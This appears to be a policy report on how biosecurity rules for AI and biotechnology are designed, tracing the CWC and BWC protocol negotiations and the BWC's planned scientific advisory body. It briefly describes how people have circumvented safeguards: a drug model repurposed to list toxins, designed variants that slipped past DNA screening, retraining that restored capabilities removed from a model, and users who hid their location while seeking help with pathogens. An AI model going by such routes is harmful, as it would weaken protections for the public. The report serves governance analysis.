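# Designing biosecurity frameworks for AI and biotechnology with disarmament experts, life scientists, industry and civil society

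## What these frameworks control and who takes part

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps biologists design proteins, plan experiments and write complete genomes for simple viruses. Some of these capabilities could also help a person or government make a biological weapon. The main international law against such weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that has banned states from developing, producing and stockpiling them since 1975. It has no inspection body, and diplomats negotiated it decades before companies sold made-to-order DNA or AI models. The American research organisation RAND says in *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* that the convention and similar norms are poorly suited to the problems current AI raises.

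Different groups hold the knowledge and the authority needed to set biosecurity rules for AI and biotechnology. AI companies can see what their users ask for, but only governments can make law, and they may not understand the models. Disarmament diplomats, life scientists, AI developers, DNA suppliers, governments and civil society organisations have therefore tried to write rules together, in what specialists call multi-stakeholder processes. The results range from ethical guidelines for scientists to a European code of practice for AI developers.

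### Safety, security and dual use

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (WHO, 2022) defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release. It defines biosecurity as the protection and control of biological agents, equipment, data, skills and information to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release. A technician accidentally infecting herself through a torn glove is thus a biosafety failure, while a colleague stealing the vial is a biosecurity failure. Because WHO's definition of biosecurity includes data, it covers rules about who may download a set of virus genomes as well as locks on freezers.

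Most work on AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues for paying more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments. Some of them are hobbyists or staff at under-resourced laboratories who mean no harm but work at the margins of normal safety rules.

Useful and dangerous biology often look the same. WHO calls knowledge, methods or products from peaceful research "dual-use" when someone could also use them to cause harm. The narrower term "dual-use research of concern" covers work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Peaceful tools can be turned to harmful uses very quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands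 of candidate toxic molecules.

Publishing research can create an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information can help someone cause harm. RAND's Meselson Center observes in a working paper that many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to release findings that carry this risk. The problem is especially acute when many people take part in designing a framework, because they cannot agree on a safeguard without discussing what it has to stop, and each additional participant learns that information.

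### Two kinds of AI model

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from broad collections of text and other material. Biologists can use them to summarise the literature, propose an experimental plan or work out why an experiment failed. Biological AI models learn mainly from protein or genome sequences. They predict what a mutation will do or generate new proteins, genes and even whole genomes. Developers trained one of the best known, Evo 2, on about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.

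The distinction matters for control because the main safeguard in a general-purpose chatbot, training it to decline dangerous requests, is not available for a genome model. A genome model takes in one stretch of sequence and returns another. As Chan and colleagues explain, it cannot detect the user's intent and so cannot refuse. Its safeguards therefore have to be external, chiefly controls on who may use it.

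A handful of large companies build the strongest general-purpose models, whereas one survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries. Of the tools examined closely in the survey and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could download and alter them. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers had released it. Chan and colleagues infer that developers often choose openness by default, without assessing the risk.

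The distinction between general-purpose AI models and specialised biological software is becoming less clear, because an agent built on a general-purpose model can operate the specialised software for a user. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, for 14 targets.

### From data to the laboratory

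Someone can intervene at several points on the path from a biological dataset to a living organism. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), organizes its chapter on prevention along much the same path.

The first control is on the data used to train AI models. Steph Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, explains in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) that models learn to design viruses from curated, laboratory-tested datasets, some of which record how transmissible or deadly a virus has been. Data holders can limit access to vetted researchers, and developers can leave such data out of training. Evo 2's developers left out viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Leaving data out therefore protects less than it appears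 to.

At the next stage, developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release and, if it is a general-purpose model, train it to refuse dangerous requests. They can also use managed access, which means giving a tool only to users who pass checks that become stricter as the risk rises. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential layer because the others depend on it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it. Owens reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model.

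A biological design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into molecules. Many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check both the sequence and the customer, a practice called synthesis screening. Suppliers mostly compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, and researchers have shown that protein-design software could produce variants that the screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers later patched the tools, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Laboratories can bypass suppliers by using benchtop machines to make DNA, so Guerra wants the same screening policies to cover sales of the equipment.

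In the laboratory, institutions can review risky experiments, train staff and require a person to approve what automated equipment does. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes the amount of manual labour that laboratory work still requires as a barrier to any plan for a weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, separates technical safeguards, which developers can apply to their own models, from "societal safeguards" such as supply-chain controls. AI companies can control their models, but they depend on others to control data, DNA and laboratories.

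### The risk in late 2026

In August 2026 Stanford researchers reported that AI had designed new viruses able to infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. The viruses do not infect people. Guerra, lead author of a RAND study published later that month, points out that the work took elite scientists with well-equipped laboratories, who designed and tested hundreds of candidates to find the right ones. The study is about preventing the catastrophic release of a pathogen developed with AI. It covers only events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and deals mostly with stopping them rather than coping afterwards. RAND proposes nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse early or deter people from trying. The measures overlap because attackers differ. RAND sorts attackers into six profiles, from a poorly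 resourced individual or small group to a state whose science is close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual or small group but will mostly fail against such a state, which others have to deter, for instance by showing that they could trace an outbreak to its source and contain it quickly.

Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and she has written that models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing critical thresholds. They disagree partly about where the threshold lies, since Moulange considers working genomes for bacterial viruses an alarming milestone, while Guerra sees them as a warning of one to come.

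Trials with volunteers have had mixed results. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virus work. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that AI helps far more with digital work than with physical work. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its result is becoming less reassuring because the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

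The risk of a biological attack also depends on whether people with the ability to carry one out intend to do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Still, Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while seeking Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Nobody can put a firm probability on an attack, so the case for acting early rests largely on how long defences take to build. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts expect the hardest defences to take more than four years to build, and several to weaken if the United States acts alone.

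### What each group brings and wants

Disarmament experts bring knowledge of treaty law and long experience of verification, which means checking whether states keep their promises. They know that the BWC bans biological agents according to their purpose, so the same bacterial culture is lawful in a vaccine plant but unlawful in a weapons programme. Software that matches sequences cannot distinguish these uses. Disarmament experts want new rules to reinforce the treaty, and some have reason to be wary of voluntary codes that let governments avoid their obligations.

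Life scientists supply the technical judgement. A new genome is not necessarily dangerous. A pathogen capable of mass harm would need further traits, such as efficient spread between hosts, and it takes a biologist to say which results bear on those traits. Scientists also have good reason to want their data kept open. Guerra told Owens that biological data are freely available because biology is "for discovery and saving lives". Restrictions that slow an attacker can also slow vaccine development, which would hinder the same scientists whose expertise the restrictions depend on.

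Companies control the products, so they can put a safeguard in place long before a parliament can vote on one. They also see evidence that nobody else has, such as the five cases Anthropic disclosed. They want rules that are predictable, bind their competitors equally and protect their trade secrets. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support for written screening requirements among the reasons the idea has advanced in American politics, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape a rule for their own benefit. Interests also differ between industries. Guerra writes that in June 2026 the chief executives of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to DNA screening. The duty to screen would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so it is easier for an AI company to endorse than a limit on its own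 models.

Only governments can turn a recommendation into law, and only they have intelligence services that might know who is trying to build a weapon. They want security, but they also want their own biotechnology and AI industries to outcompete foreign rivals. RAND's list of possible attackers includes states, so the rules a government helps write may be aimed at rival states or, conceivably, at itself.

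WHO defines civil society as groups that work in citizens' interest outside government and business. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) says these groups connect scientists with the public and can spot gaps in a system and mobilise political commitment. They can question a company's claims without risking market share, keep attention on a subject when ministers change, and speak for people whom neither firms nor delegations represent. Some also initiate talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, worked with RAND to gather about 25 experts from government, industry and research for a workshop alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Such groups depend on donors, who have their own priorities.

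### Forms of participation

Consultation is the most common form of participation and the weakest. For WHO's 2022 framework, participants gave advice and WHO issued the text as its own. WHO held three dialogues in 2020, two consultation meetings in 2021 and an online call for comments in early 2022, with funding from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada. At the second meeting, 47 experts discussed the findings of three working groups (WHO, 2021). The BWC's support unit and the United Nations' disarmament research institute sent staff to the consultations, and many journal editors attended. The attendance lists for the dialogues and meetings include no AI developer or DNA-synthesis company, although the main control points are now in those two industries.

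People with a seat in the process have influence because they attend by right, see drafts and can answer other people's objections. The person who writes the draft has more, because everyone else must spend effort to change the wording. But drafters may lack authority. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, by Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, describes a workshop whose participants drew up countermeasures and set out which stakeholders should be responsible for them, though those stakeholders remained free to ignore the result.

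BWC members decide by consensus, so any member state can veto a decision. The people who draft a text may not be the ones who can block it. For example, a scientist who wrote the central definition in a technical text has no vote on it, but a diplomat without the expertise to write the text can block it.

### Six questions

Two processes can invite the same kinds of people and still work quite differently. Six questions bring the differences out.

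1. Who convenes the process, and who pays? The convener admits the participants and sets the agenda, and a funder can end the work by leaving.
2. Who is in the room? An industry that had no part in a rule may find it unworkable, and a country that had none may ignore it.
3. Who decides, and by what rule? Consensus protects the weakest participant and gives the most reluctant one control of the pace.
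4. Who may see sensitive information? Those who judge a safeguard need to know its weak points, which an attacker would also like to know.
5. What is binding, and on whom? The same sentence has one effect in a guideline, another in a contract and a third in a statute.
6. Who checks compliance, and what happens to those who fail? Under the BWC, after half a century, no inspectorate does the checking.

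## Industry's part in earlier chemical and biological weapons negotiations

The BWC has no inspectors partly because an attempt to provide them collapsed in July 2001. More than 50 governments had spent over six years negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty under which states would have declared certain biological sites and admitted international visitors to them. The American drug industry opposed important parts of it. A few years earlier, the American chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which lets inspectors into the industry's plants. The two industries differed partly for the reason commonly given, that governments brought chemical companies into the talks early and kept drug companies out. The industries also had different things to lose, and chemical weapons are easier to find than biological ones.

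### How chemical companies came to support inspections

In 1978 the US delegation to the chemical weapons talks in Geneva invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the leading American trade association, to advise it. The arrangement lasted several years and built trust on both sides, according to *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998). Chemical associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own governments.

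Companies also had a reputation to protect. Private sales, often beyond the reach of government controls, had helped chemical weapons spread during the 1980s. Even so, the big producers disagreed about inspections, mainly because they feared losing industrial secrets. In September 1989 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a conference in Canberra to break the impasse. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms" reported that nearly 70 governments attended, along with representatives of 95% of the world's chemical production. After months of private negotiation among the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries, the manufacturers issued a seven-point statement backing a treaty to destroy all existing stockpiles and the factories that made them. Developing countries held out longest because they worried that a ban would slow their economic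 growth.

Evans then sent a small team to Geneva. Its scientific adviser, Mathews, drafted the treaty's lists of chemicals and its technical rules on verification. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* credits him with widening the range of industrial plants open to checks, so companies' support did not lead to a narrower treaty.

Governments tested the inspection procedures before agreeing on them. Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection in the chemical industry as early as June 1986, according to a catalogue kept by CBW Events. Many other states ran trials at chemical plants and military sites in the late 1980s. Negotiators used the results to correct the draft procedures, and they came closer to agreement on inspection.

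Industry's clearest influence on the treaty is a set of rules that arms-control specialists call "managed access". Here the term means that inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see, not that users of AI tools are vetted. A plant manager may switch off computers, lock away documents, cover equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors take samples. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. Donald Mahley, who later led the US delegation to the BWC protocol talks, describes two of the solutions in his memoir of those talks, *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (Mahley, 2010). Inspectors would sample only at points in the process where no secret catalyst was present, and would have only a restricted view of control panels that might reveal temperatures or pressures.

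Tucker credits the CMA with shaping the provisions on access and confidentiality, but not the rules on what companies must declare. How far industry changed those rules, which are based on weight, is unclear. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a presentation by a US Commerce Department official, lists thresholds from one kilogram for the most tightly controlled industrial chemicals to 200 tonnes for plants making ordinary ones.

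The CMA eventually pledged its "unqualified support" for the convention. Tucker credits the association's long involvement in the drafting for this endorsement, which he considers crucial to the Senate's approval. Mahley agrees that the Senate would not have ratified the treaty without the industry, but he remembers its support as solid from the outset. If he is right, involvement cannot fully explain that support, since companies that already wanted a treaty would have been easy to involve. However, the split over inspections before Canberra suggests that at least some companies needed persuading. Their decision to support the treaty later proved sound, at least in Australia, where the government reported in DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that inspectors had done their work without exposing confidential information or unduly disrupting business.

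### The protocol to the BWC

The United States blocked formal negotiations on verifying the BWC in 1991 and agreed only to a study by a group of government experts known as VEREX. The experts examined 21 possible measures and could not agree on how to verify the treaty, but they reported that each measure might strengthen it. In 1994, with a new administration in Washington, BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding text. The group was open to every member state and decided by consensus. Its mandate already required negotiators to protect commercial secrets, as Dando notes in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol*.

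Under the draft's three main parts, states would declare relevant sites every year, officials from a new international body would visit some of them, and members could demand an investigation if they suspected a violation. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on, and brackets surround most of the obligations in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997). One bracketed passage would have made vaccine plants report the average quantities they had produced in the previous year. Another would have covered factories with more than a certain capacity in fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow.

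The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' association, endorsed the aim of the protocol in 1996. It accepted investigations of suspected violations, provided that three-quarters of the new body's governing council voted for each one and that the company being investigated made the final decision about what was secret. It rejected visits to sites that nobody had accused of a violation. Negotiators were considering two kinds of such visits, random visits to check that declarations were accurate and "clarification visits" to settle a question about a particular declaration.

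For three years American officials could not agree on inspections. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted light inspections, while National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. In January 1998 they compromised by ruling out random visits and proposing clarification visits. Tucker reports that nobody consulted PhRMA about the new position. That July, PhRMA and the associations for biotechnology and animal medicines wrote to senior officials asking them to withdraw a paper on clarification visits. Six weeks passed without a reply, and the paper went before the Ad Hoc Group. An industry source told the reporter Lisa Seachrist that the companies regarded this as "a major loss of trust in the administration".

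Mahley, by contrast, recalls considerable government effort to consult industry. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can meet with an industry many times and still settle the text without it. Drug companies had plenty of contact with the government, but they lacked the role of drafting adviser that the CMA had held since 1978.

### The drug companies' objections and the replies

Drug companies argued that they had more secrets to lose than makers of bulk chemicals, and that their secrets were harder to hide. Tucker mentions that the DNA sequences in the microbe used to make human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. Mahley describes manufacturers who kept their markets after a patent expired because their drug was slightly purer than the generic copies, in one case by as little as three per cent. They feared that a visitor could work out the reason for this purity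 just by seeing how the production line was arranged, which covering a control panel would not hide.

Companies were just as worried about false accusations. The public might mistake a clarification visit for an investigation, and a hostile state could request one as harassment or retaliation. The industry had also had a bad experience with visits. In the early 1990s, after British and American teams had visited suspected weapons sites in Russia, the Russians demanded visits in return, including to a few American companies. They said they could not "rule out" that someone might convert the plants to make weapons, though they did not allege that the companies were making any. Executives at the companies told others in the industry what had happened.

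Finally, companies doubted that visits would catch anybody, because an offender with advance warning could flush the equipment with bleach. And if detailed declarations led to visits, honest companies would have a reason to declare as little as possible.

Some of the fullest replies came from a group at the University of Bradford in Britain, which used money from charities to write dozens of papers for the negotiators. In *Visits*, Pearson (1999), a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, argued that a random visit was not an accusation because it formed part of a routine check. He also argued that if negotiators exempted any type of site, its declarations would become less accurate over time, and that a violator would be unlikely to use a declared site for weapons work if inspectors might visit, even rarely. This last argument is limited because the violator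 could move to an undeclared site.

The Bradford group also said that critics were judging the protocol by the wrong standard, because its purpose was to make biological work more transparent and so build confidence over time. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote a July 2001 Bradford paper that calls it misleading to describe the text as a verification protocol in the narrow sense. Without declarations and visits, governments would have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates, which tend towards the worst case.

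Industry and the protocol's supporters agreed on more than their argument over visits suggests. In August 2000 members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, published a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). Both organisations accepted annual declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access on the CWC model. They wanted American law to let the managers of private sites, rather than officials, decide what visitors could see. They still disagreed about visits made without an accusation, which the scientists thought essential and the companies thought too risky.

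### What visits and inspections found

The American government ran a trial visit at one of its own facilities. According to Brown's summary, the visitors picked up only limited proprietary information, which suggests that the safeguards mostly worked. But the visitors became more suspicious where their hosts refused access, even though the hosts offered alternatives. The organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site had never done weapons work and never would. Supporters of the protocol could fairly answer that it did not require anyone to prove that. A single visit to a government-owned site is also weak evidence of how a visit to a commercial drug plant would go.

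Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996. Pearson cites it as evidence that visitors could stay on for a few days to give the host country technical advice. That would have made the protocol more attractive to developing countries, but it has no bearing on whether visitors could detect a weapon.

American negotiators also made friendly practice visits to companies. The draft rules concentrated on laboratories at the two highest of four levels of biological containment, and most manufacturers believed that they worked at the second level and would avoid inspection. The visitors found that many of them followed procedures equivalent to the third level to meet drug regulators' purity standards. Many more American sites might therefore have been open to inspection than expected, which alarmed the companies and made the US delegation doubt that an affordable inspectorate could cope.

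Inspectors with stronger powers had found real weapons programmes. According to Mahley, the British and American teams in Russia saw conditions that had almost no possible peaceful explanation. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors discovered that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. But intelligence had guided the teams in Russia, and the inspectors in Iraq had powers that no state would accept in a negotiated treaty. These cases show that inspectors can uncover a large programme when they know where to look and can keep asking questions, but not that an occasional visit to an ordinary vaccine plant would reveal much.

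### Testing the explanation

Tucker warned in 1998 that the dispute between PhRMA and the White House could prevent the Senate from approving the protocol, but the text never reached the Senate. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. Like the industry, he objected that visits might expose trade secrets or lead to unfounded allegations, but his main argument was that the protocol would not deter a state that wanted biological weapons.

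That argument rests on the difference between chemistry and biology. A militarily useful stock of sarin weighs tons and needs a large plant, whereas a few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough, and Tucker estimates that someone could produce them in a 50-litre fermenter within weeks. The United States estimated that it had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites. Biological findings are also harder to interpret. Mahley points out that sarin at a site means a weapons programme, whereas anthrax may be there for work on an animal vaccine.

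These are strong reasons to expect less from biological inspections, but they do not fully explain the American decision. Britain had the same knowledge of biology and also had a large drug industry, yet it was among the strongest supporters of random visits.

Several states had also admitted to having chemical weapons stockpiles and factories, so the CWC could require them to declare and destroy these while inspectors watched. No state admitted to a biological stockpile after the BWC came into force. This difference helps explain why governments found the CWC worth having. It explains less about the companies' positions, because the Bradford group argued that both treaties dealt with materials and equipment in civilian industry that had peaceful uses.

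American policy changed more than once. The Clinton administration accepted that a protocol could be useful without making the BWC fully verifiable, and in July 1998 the United States joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. The Bush administration reviewed the policy in 2001 and rejected the text. Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that American concerns had not changed since 1995, but he later wrote that concluding a protocol was "never a priority objective" for senior political leaders. The Pentagon had its own reason to oppose intrusive visits, since it had biodefence laboratories to protect.

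Other states may have been ready to block the protocol too. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed whatever Washington did. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities that could have sheltered illegal work, while Iran, China and others wanted to abolish Western export controls. Under the consensus rule, any of them could block agreement. Ward was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001 and had an interest in spreading the blame. Pearson, Dando and Sims, who had campaigned for the protocol, point out in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that just before the United States rejected the chairman's text, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed it as the basis for a decision. Backing a text as a basis is easier than accepting it, though, and only that May a group including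 China, Iran and Pakistan had insisted on returning to the older, heavily bracketed draft. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* also describes hard-line non-aligned states as no keener on a protocol than the United States appeared to be.

Early involvement probably accounts for part of the contrast. It helped produce inspection rules that chemical companies could accept, and it gave the CWC an ally in the Senate that the protocol never had. Had American officials treated PhRMA as they treated the CMA, the companies might have accepted clarification visits with strong safeguards. But the joint paper of 2000 shows that they still opposed such visits after agreeing with the protocol's supporters on much else. An agreement with the companies also would not have removed the Pentagon's objections or another state's veto.

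Chemical companies had done practical work before their treaty, and some of that work began in biology only after the protocol had failed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, invited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan trial inspections of their own plants. Governments have since returned to compliance and verification, which are among the seven topics before the BWC working group described in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

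## The Biological Weapons Convention's planned scientific advisory body

The working group that has returned to verification is also trying to give the BWC its first permanent source of scientific advice. Article XII requires members to take new science into account when they review the treaty, which they do at a Review Conference roughly every five years. Between conferences, no standing group of scientists is responsible for telling them what has changed. When the working group met in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited the recent reports of AI-designed viruses. He warned that governments' understanding of the technology might fall behind what it can do, CBW Events reported.

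After four years of talks, governments agree on most of the planned body's design. But when they met for their last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, they had not yet agreed to create it.

### The 2022 mandate

The Ninth Review Conference set up the working group in 2022 and opened it to every member state. It gave the group seven topics: international cooperation, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said the conference's main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock, which began when the protocol talks collapsed in 2001.

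The conference also called for two new bodies, known to diplomats as "mechanisms". One would review science and technology and advise member states, and the other would promote cooperation in peaceful biology. The conference did not create either body, but decided to develop both "with a view to establishing" them and told the working group to recommend how.

The group received 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. But when the December 2025 session closed, delegates had formally agreed on only about half of their draft final report, according to CBW Events. A finished report would contain only recommendations, which the Tenth Review Conference would have to accept in 2027.

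### How the body would work

Meyer circulated a full design for the advisory body on 1 October 2025 in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Delegates have since changed parts of the design but kept the main structure.

Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad survey of its assigned topics. A smaller Reporting Committee would meet twice a year, for three days each time, and study the same topics to produce findings and recommendations. The Review Conference would choose up to 25 committee members from candidates put forward by governments.

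For questions that need specialists neither body has, the committee could propose a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders. Member states would approve the group by a "silence procedure", under which it goes ahead unless a government objects, but it could start only once it had enough money. In February 2026 delegates settled on 60 days' notice for convening such a group and allowed its members to agree to meet sooner (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

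If governments wanted advice on AI models that design virus genomes, the Review Conference would first have to choose a broad theme that covered the subject. The Review Group would survey the field, the committee would assess the risks and benefits, and a temporary group could bring in people who build the models. Governments would not have to follow the advice, because the body would have no authority over policy.

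The experts would serve in a personal capacity, normally for three years with one possible renewal. The treaty's member states would pay for the regular meetings through their compulsory contributions to its budget. The 2025 draft would add three staff for the science body to the treaty's support unit, which has only four people.

On 18 August 2026, delegates argued at length about how often the advice should reach governments. Meyer asked whether he could remove the square brackets around a phrase that sent the committee's annual reports to the Review Conference, which meets every five years. Removing the brackets meant accepting the phrase, and nobody objected. South Korea's delegate then explained that he had thought Meyer was deleting it, and France and Panama had also misunderstood.

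Britain's delegate said that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. Russia's delegate replied that Article XII gives the review of science to the Review Conference. Meyer concluded that they had "lost half an hour for nothing", according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the debate.

A small group led by Pakistan solved the problem the next day. The committee would report through the Review Group, which would report to member states every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. The compromise would give governments timely advice, but it puts a large body of government nominees between the 25 experts and the people they are supposed to advise.

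Appointing the first committee is also awkward. Under a plan that gained support in February, the body's chair would compile a list of committee members for the Review Conference to approve, but the body cannot have a chair until the conference has created it. CBW Events concluded that delegates would need a special arrangement for the first round.

### Green, yellow and white text

Meyer's draft uses colours to track agreement. Delegates have accepted the green text in a formal session and the yellow text only in informal consultations. The rest is still open, with disputed proposals in square brackets, as in the protocol drafts.

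Green text doesn't bind anyone either. Delegates accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, which here means on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document. If they don't, every government may return to its earlier position. A government can therefore more safely concede a point about experts before it knows what it will get on trade, but a dispute over one paragraph can also undo agreement on all the others.

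On the second day of the August session, Meyer announced that 90.6 per cent of the text was green. At the close, the support unit reported 93.5 per cent, but that figure also included yellow text. The formally agreed share therefore rose by no more than about three percentage points over the rest of the week.

These percentages also overstate how close delegates were to agreement, because Meyer had set aside some of the hardest subjects so that they could work through the others. These were the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, and economic sanctions. In February, when delegates had formally or informally agreed to about 75 per cent of the text, he had already warned that the rest might be the hardest part.

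Some yellow text was less settled than it looked. On the first day in August, a delegation objected to turning the first yellow paragraph green, and others objected to later ones. Meyer asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they would not stand by the results. "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," he told them.

Russia held back for a reason that had little to do with the science body. Its delegate repeatedly refused to turn yellow paragraphs about the body green until other delegations did the same for a paragraph in a different annex. When Meyer asked whether Russia had any problem with a list of ten reserve experts, the delegate named no problem and repeated the condition. Such bargaining is normal when no part of a text is final until all of it is, but it lets a government delay a clause to which it has stated no objection.

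### Choosing the experts

The August draft contained three bracketed phrases about who the experts should be. One called for "due reflection" of equitable geographical distribution, another for gender balance, and a third for equal opportunities for men and women to take part.

Niger proposed replacing "distribution" with "representation" and choosing the experts in a way "reflecting" that representation, without the word "due". Its delegate explained that the existing phrase required only a best effort, whereas Niger wanted an actual outcome. The difference could matter on a committee of at most 25 members, because a conference that only had to consider geography could still pick most of them from a few countries with large biotechnology industries.

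South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Iran and China supported "representation". Of the other two phrases, several delegates wanted "gender balance", Russia and Iran preferred "equal opportunities", and China would accept either. The United States wanted none of the three. When Meyer asked whether it could join the consensus, its delegate answered, "regrettably, we cannot".

The American delegate did not argue in the exchange that a small committee should have the best specialists, wherever they come from, although one could make that case. Meyer replied that UN members had negotiated these expressions over many years. He then moved on without resolving the clause.

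Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, even though governments nominate them, but have not settled what should happen if an expert hides a conflict of interest. This matters especially for AI, because many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that sell them.

The 2025 draft at least partly addressed conflicts of interest. The body's chair could ask an expert with a conflict to withdraw from the matter, and the chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss anyone who broke the code of conduct. The paragraph delegates considered in August called only for a statement to the support unit. Germany's delegate recalled that negotiators had deleted earlier wording on the subject.

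"There is no teeth in this," Meyer said, giving the example of an expert who owns shares in a big biological company and doesn't disclose them. He asked whether the others should blame the expert or the country that made the nomination.

Russia wanted to drop the paragraph. Its delegate argued that the nominating government should vouch for its expert, and that somebody could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India proposed a voluntary declaration as a compromise. Panama objected that this could undermine the whole body, and Britain suggested that the relevant chair should review the membership of anyone who had made a false or incomplete statement.

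Canada's delegate, a scientist by training, said that researchers routinely declare their interests and that nobody treats a declaration as a punishment. The American delegate agreed, adding that people with useful experience often have such interests and that governments should know about those interests when they weigh the advice.

The most relevant evidence came from Poland, whose delegate discussed a similar rule for the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the CWC. The delegate had not seen a government abuse that rule to attack a board member. This is one diplomat's recollection, and India's delegate mentioned concerns that the issue had become politicised under the same treaty. Still, a declaration can do some good without a formal penalty. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has sat on advisory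 committees, notes that an expert caught making a false declaration could lose future posts and funding. Delegates left the matter open.

### Cooperation and export controls

The science body cannot go ahead on its own because delegates treat it and the cooperation body as a pair. They have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other, which CBW Events attributes to some delegates' belief that the two need equal prominence. Because a single report covers both, a government that cares mainly about cooperation can withhold its agreement on science until it is satisfied with the outcome on cooperation, and vice versa.

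The cooperation body would put into practice Article X of the BWC, which gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Under the BWC Working Group's 2025 draft, a country could apply for money, for example, to train laboratory staff or improve its detection of disease outbreaks. A steering group of 20 states would select projects, and all members would approve them as a package at their annual meeting.

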